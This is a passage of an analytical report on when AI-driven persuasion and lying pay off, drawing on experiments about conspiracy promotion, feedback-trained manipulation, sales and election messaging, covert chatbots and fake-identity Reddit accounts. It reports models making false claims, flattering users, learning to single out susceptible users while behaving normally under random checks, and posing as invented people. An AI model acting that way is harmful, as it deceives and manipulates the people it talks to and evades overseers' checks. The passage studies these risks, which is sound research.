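None of these experiments compared an openly honest persuader with a manipulative one on the same action and then followed people over time. Researchers could do this with a petition. One model would tell people that its purpose was to get signatures, give the strongest accurate case and help willing people sign. The other would have the same facts and write the same amount, but would hide its purpose and add guilt and false urgency.

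Counting signatures would show which model initially got more people to sign. A week later, the researchers could tell each signer how the model had tried to persuade them and offer to remove their name. If the manipulative model collected more signatures but then lost many of them, its advantage would have depended on people not knowing its tactics.

Lasting false beliefs are harder to study safely, but a study could use a harmless, made-up subject, such as the history of a fictional board game. Some people would hear a true account of the invented history and others a false one, and researchers would tell everyone the correct version after a month. The delay would give false beliefs time to fade on their own, which was not possible in the conspiracy experiments.

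## When persuaders and developers have an incentive to manipulate

A persuader deciding whether to lie has to weigh the immediate gain against the risk of getting caught. Figures from the conspiracy experiments suggest that lying helps a lot mainly when the persuader has a weak case, and that it can be worthwhile even if someone corrects a fair share of the lies. Training a model to persuade, sell or please can also make it less truthful, even if its developers don't intend that. So far neither deliberate lying nor this side effect of training has had much visible effect on politics, probably because few people will sit through a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

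### When lying pays

In its simplest form, manipulation pays when:

extra persuasive effect > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

In Costello and colleagues' experiments with the standard GPT-4o, permission to lie raised the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory from 4.55 points to 11.9, a gain of 7.35. When a second model then corrected the lies, belief fell by 15.1 points (11.9 + 3.2), ending up 3.2 points below where it had started. Lying therefore gives the persuader no advantage on average once the chance of a correction reaches 7.35 ÷ 15.1, or about 49 per cent.

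| Persuader's side | Effect with lying allowed | Effect under truth constraint | Gain from lying | Chance of correction at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the conspiracy theory | 11.9 | 4.55 | 7.35 | 49% |
| Against it | 12.9 | 10.98 | 1.92 | 13% |

The 13 per cent is a guess, because it assumes that a debunker who was caught would lose the same 15.1 points. The loss might be smaller, since people who have heard a few lies against a false theory still have good reasons to reject it. But the debunker may also have nothing to gain, because the rough interval for the 1.92 points includes zero. The interval for the promoter's gain runs from about 4.8 to 9.9 points.

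The promoter's break-even point of 49 per cent is probably too high for someone who can choose their model, because it includes the conversations in which the truth-constrained GPT-4o stopped arguing for the theory. Compared with using a truthful model that kept arguing for its assigned side, lying would add only about 4.1 points and would stop being worthwhile at about 27 per cent.

Either way, the temptation is greatest for people whose true evidence is weak. Binder (2026) similarly argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. If the commuter in the invented town would save £60 a month by taking the bus, the bus company's chatbot only has to show them the sums. Binder expects capable models to be very good at finding actions that benefit both sides, which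 would make honest persuasion more profitable. But the bus company also earns money from commuters who would be better off driving, and an honest chatbot would have little evidence to persuade them with.

### The chance of being caught, and what it costs

Listeners rarely notice false claims during a conversation, and being misled doesn't seem to make them trust AI much less. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust rose slightly more after promotion, but that difference reversed when the researchers combined all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, as did the difference in people's ratings of the model. A liar therefore can't count on earning extra trust, but may keep enough to mislead the same person again. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

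People also argue less with a chatbot than with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a human, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it. Arguing back can reveal that someone has no good answer, so arguing less probably protects a dishonest chatbot too, although a discussion of exercise times offers few opportunities to lie.

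Talking to more people makes exposure likelier. Suppose one listener in 1,000 discovers a particular lie and makes it public. After 1,000 conversations, the chance that someone has exposed it is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

After 5,000 conversations, the chance that at least one person discovers a lie is above 99 per cent. That should worry a campaign that prints the same false figure on every leaflet, but a chatbot can give each person a different false figure in a private conversation, so one discovery may expose only one lie.

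A bad reputation can make a persuader less effective, and this may happen to honest persuaders too. In the experiment on economic misconceptions in which ChatGPT was instructed not to deceive anyone, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of the 2,144 American participants that the model was biased against their party. This reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, and people pushed back more during the conversation. The accusation had this effect whether or not ChatGPT had done anything to deserve it. If rivals can damage a truthful model's reputation this easily, there is less to gain from being truthful.

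General warnings have the same drawback. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut changes in political attitudes by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Telling participants which side the model would take as well made no significant difference. The reduction didn't vary significantly among 32 estimates, which covered 15 political topics and both factual and emotional appeals about housing.

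If a warning reduced every GPT-4o effect by 48 per cent, the promoter's gain from lying would fall from 7.35 points to 3.8. But a truthful debunker would lose 5.3 of its 10.98 points. Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories, which they didn't test.

Revealing what a chatbot is hiding penalizes concealment more directly, because a persuader who had been open from the start would have no secret to expose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the notice quoting the chatbot's secret instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

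### Manipulation that nobody orders

So far the persuader has been someone who decides to lie, but a language model can also become manipulative because its training rewards results. In the terms of the model above, the reward includes the extra persuasive effect but not the penalty for being caught, unless the developer adds one. Wei and colleagues in effect added this penalty when they deducted points for forbidden tactics in their courtroom game.

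*Risks from AI persuasion*, an early set of recommendations, advised against fine-tuning models on naive customer feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users who would reward it. Even when only about 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved normally with everyone else, which would make the manipulation hard to find in a random check.

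A milder version reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery. *Machine Bullshit*, later that year, and Wei and colleagues' courtroom games in 2026 added evidence that rewarding approval or persuasion can make models less honest.

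El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

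The table shows the results of the second method. A win means that the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so a win rate of 50 per cent would be a tie. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading, meaning that they misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Wins above 50% (points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
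|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and its election figures combine results from different models.

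The extra falsehoods can't explain most of the gain in sales. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by about 0.3 percentage points after training. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points. So a company that filtered out misleading messages would probably keep most of its gains, and nearly all of them in Llama's case. Without a filter, a seller that sent a million pitches would send about 3,000 more misleading ones than before training, and might never notice.

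El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This suggests training on a simulated audience can produce messages that real customers like. It doesn't show that customers liked the misleading messages, and El and Zou did no such check for elections or social media, where disinformation rose most.

Threatening to punish liars has less effect on this kind of manipulation, because nobody has decided to lie. Someone has to look for it, and the company may have little reason to. El and Zou point out that misleading messages usually harm the public rather than the company, unless a court holds the company liable.

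### What holds persuaders and developers back

Telling a model to be truthful is easy, and doing so sharply reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. But the person writing the prompt would often gain by leaving the instruction out. The instruction may also fail to counteract training, since El and Zou's models became more misleading even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

If true-sounding facts persuade best, people also have a reason to tamper with the supply of facts. *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic scenario in which rival political groups look for helpful facts, then invent them, then try to influence the institutions that produce facts so that favorable ones end up in language models. A model could then follow an instruction to be truthful and still mislead people. The essay argues for a more hopeful view, that partly corrupted facts would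 still have some value.

Refusals don't depend on the persuader's cooperation, and GPT-5.2's behaviour in the conspiracy experiments shows that a developer can build them in. But the three other models in the same experiment usually complied, so a persuader could switch models. A persuader could also remove a model's safeguards.

Taken literally, the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models forbid paltering as well as false statements. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model never to create a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. In its 2025 Model Spec, a guide to model behaviour, OpenAI told its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts.

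Anthropic's honesty rules allow some one-sided writing, however. They apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so a persuasive essay doesn't count as a lie when the user has asked for one. That is reasonable because the user knows the essay is one-sided, but its eventual readers may not. The rules also don't guarantee that Claude will be honest. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims when promoting a theory, even though the participants hadn't asked anyone to mislead them.

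Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three conditions hold. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And they must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

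Such a fine could easily exceed the gain from lying, but the conditions exclude many cases. A chatbot that steals someone's savings by posing as a romantic partner would probably meet every condition. The chatbot that invented a 40 per cent fall in traffic probably wouldn't, because a commuter who supports a £5 charge on false grounds has suffered little harm. Most of the effects in the experiments were opinion shifts of 5 to 20 points, and it would be hard to prove that such a shift caused a particular person's decision.

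The Act is less clear about manipulation that nobody told the model to use. It covers techniques that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so a company can't excuse itself just by saying it meant no harm. But it also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and it isn't obvious how that word applies to tactics a model learned while being trained to win customers.

### Why little AI persuasion is visible outside experiments

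All these calculations assume that people are listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion usually fails because people don't listen in the first place. Participants in experiments agree to a long conversation and give the chatbot their full attention, whereas a doorstep canvasser has to interest people before they close the door.

Tadepalli's evidence comes mainly from the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that these weren't very effective. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got a reply from only 1.7 per cent of those it targeted, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Foreign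 influence operations have done no better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The advertising figures are weak evidence about how well conversations persuade. An advertisement can't answer questions, and in the *Science* study conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than static messages, as Simon notes. A four-point polling error can't show whether AI persuaded anyone either, since many other things affect elections and polls. The text messages are better evidence. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, the average shift among all the targeted voters would have been 0.17 points, too small for any poll to detect. The chatbots might therefore have been very persuasive without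 affecting the result.

Low response rates reduce the value of better tactics in the same way. In that campaign, a lie that added another 4 points to each conversation would have raised the average by 0.07 points. Doubling the share of voters who replied, from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent, would have raised it by 0.17 points. The cost of reaching people also limits how much money a language model saves. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is only a quarter to a half cheaper, even though generating the chatbot's text costs almost nothing.

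A chatbot that people use every day already has an audience to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one of three groups used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

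This study is the strongest evidence that experiments overstate the danger, because it measured the effect of persuasion in ordinary use. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the secret arguments had to wait until the conversation allowed them, so the result doesn't show that openness is ten times as persuasive as concealment. A secret persuader that changed the subject to the policy more often might have had more influence, though it would also have been easier to notice. The study also tested only one economic policy, whereas a company or government could tilt a chatbot's answers on hundreds of subjects.

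Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that real-world effects look small, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But his essay includes a counterexample in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. The accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors placed GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. Some of the Reddit accounts used false identities, such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

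The two percentiles measure different things, and no honest accounts took part for comparison, so the gap doesn't show how much the lies helped. The forum's users were also already willing to read arguments. Still, an invented life story gives strangers a reason to keep reading, which a better statistic may not. If attention is the main obstacle, persuaders have more reason to lie about who is speaking and less reason to lie about the facts. Persuaders who use anonymous accounts also have no reputation to lose if they are caught lying.

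The attention argument could weaken as people rely more on AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a future in which AI systems influence nearly everything a person sees or hears, including their social media and what their allies tell them, and people may be unable to avoid AI. Unlike Kalla's participants, people in that future might not be able to get their news and opinions from elsewhere. Other AI systems would help only if someone had set them up to catch the persuading AI's lies.
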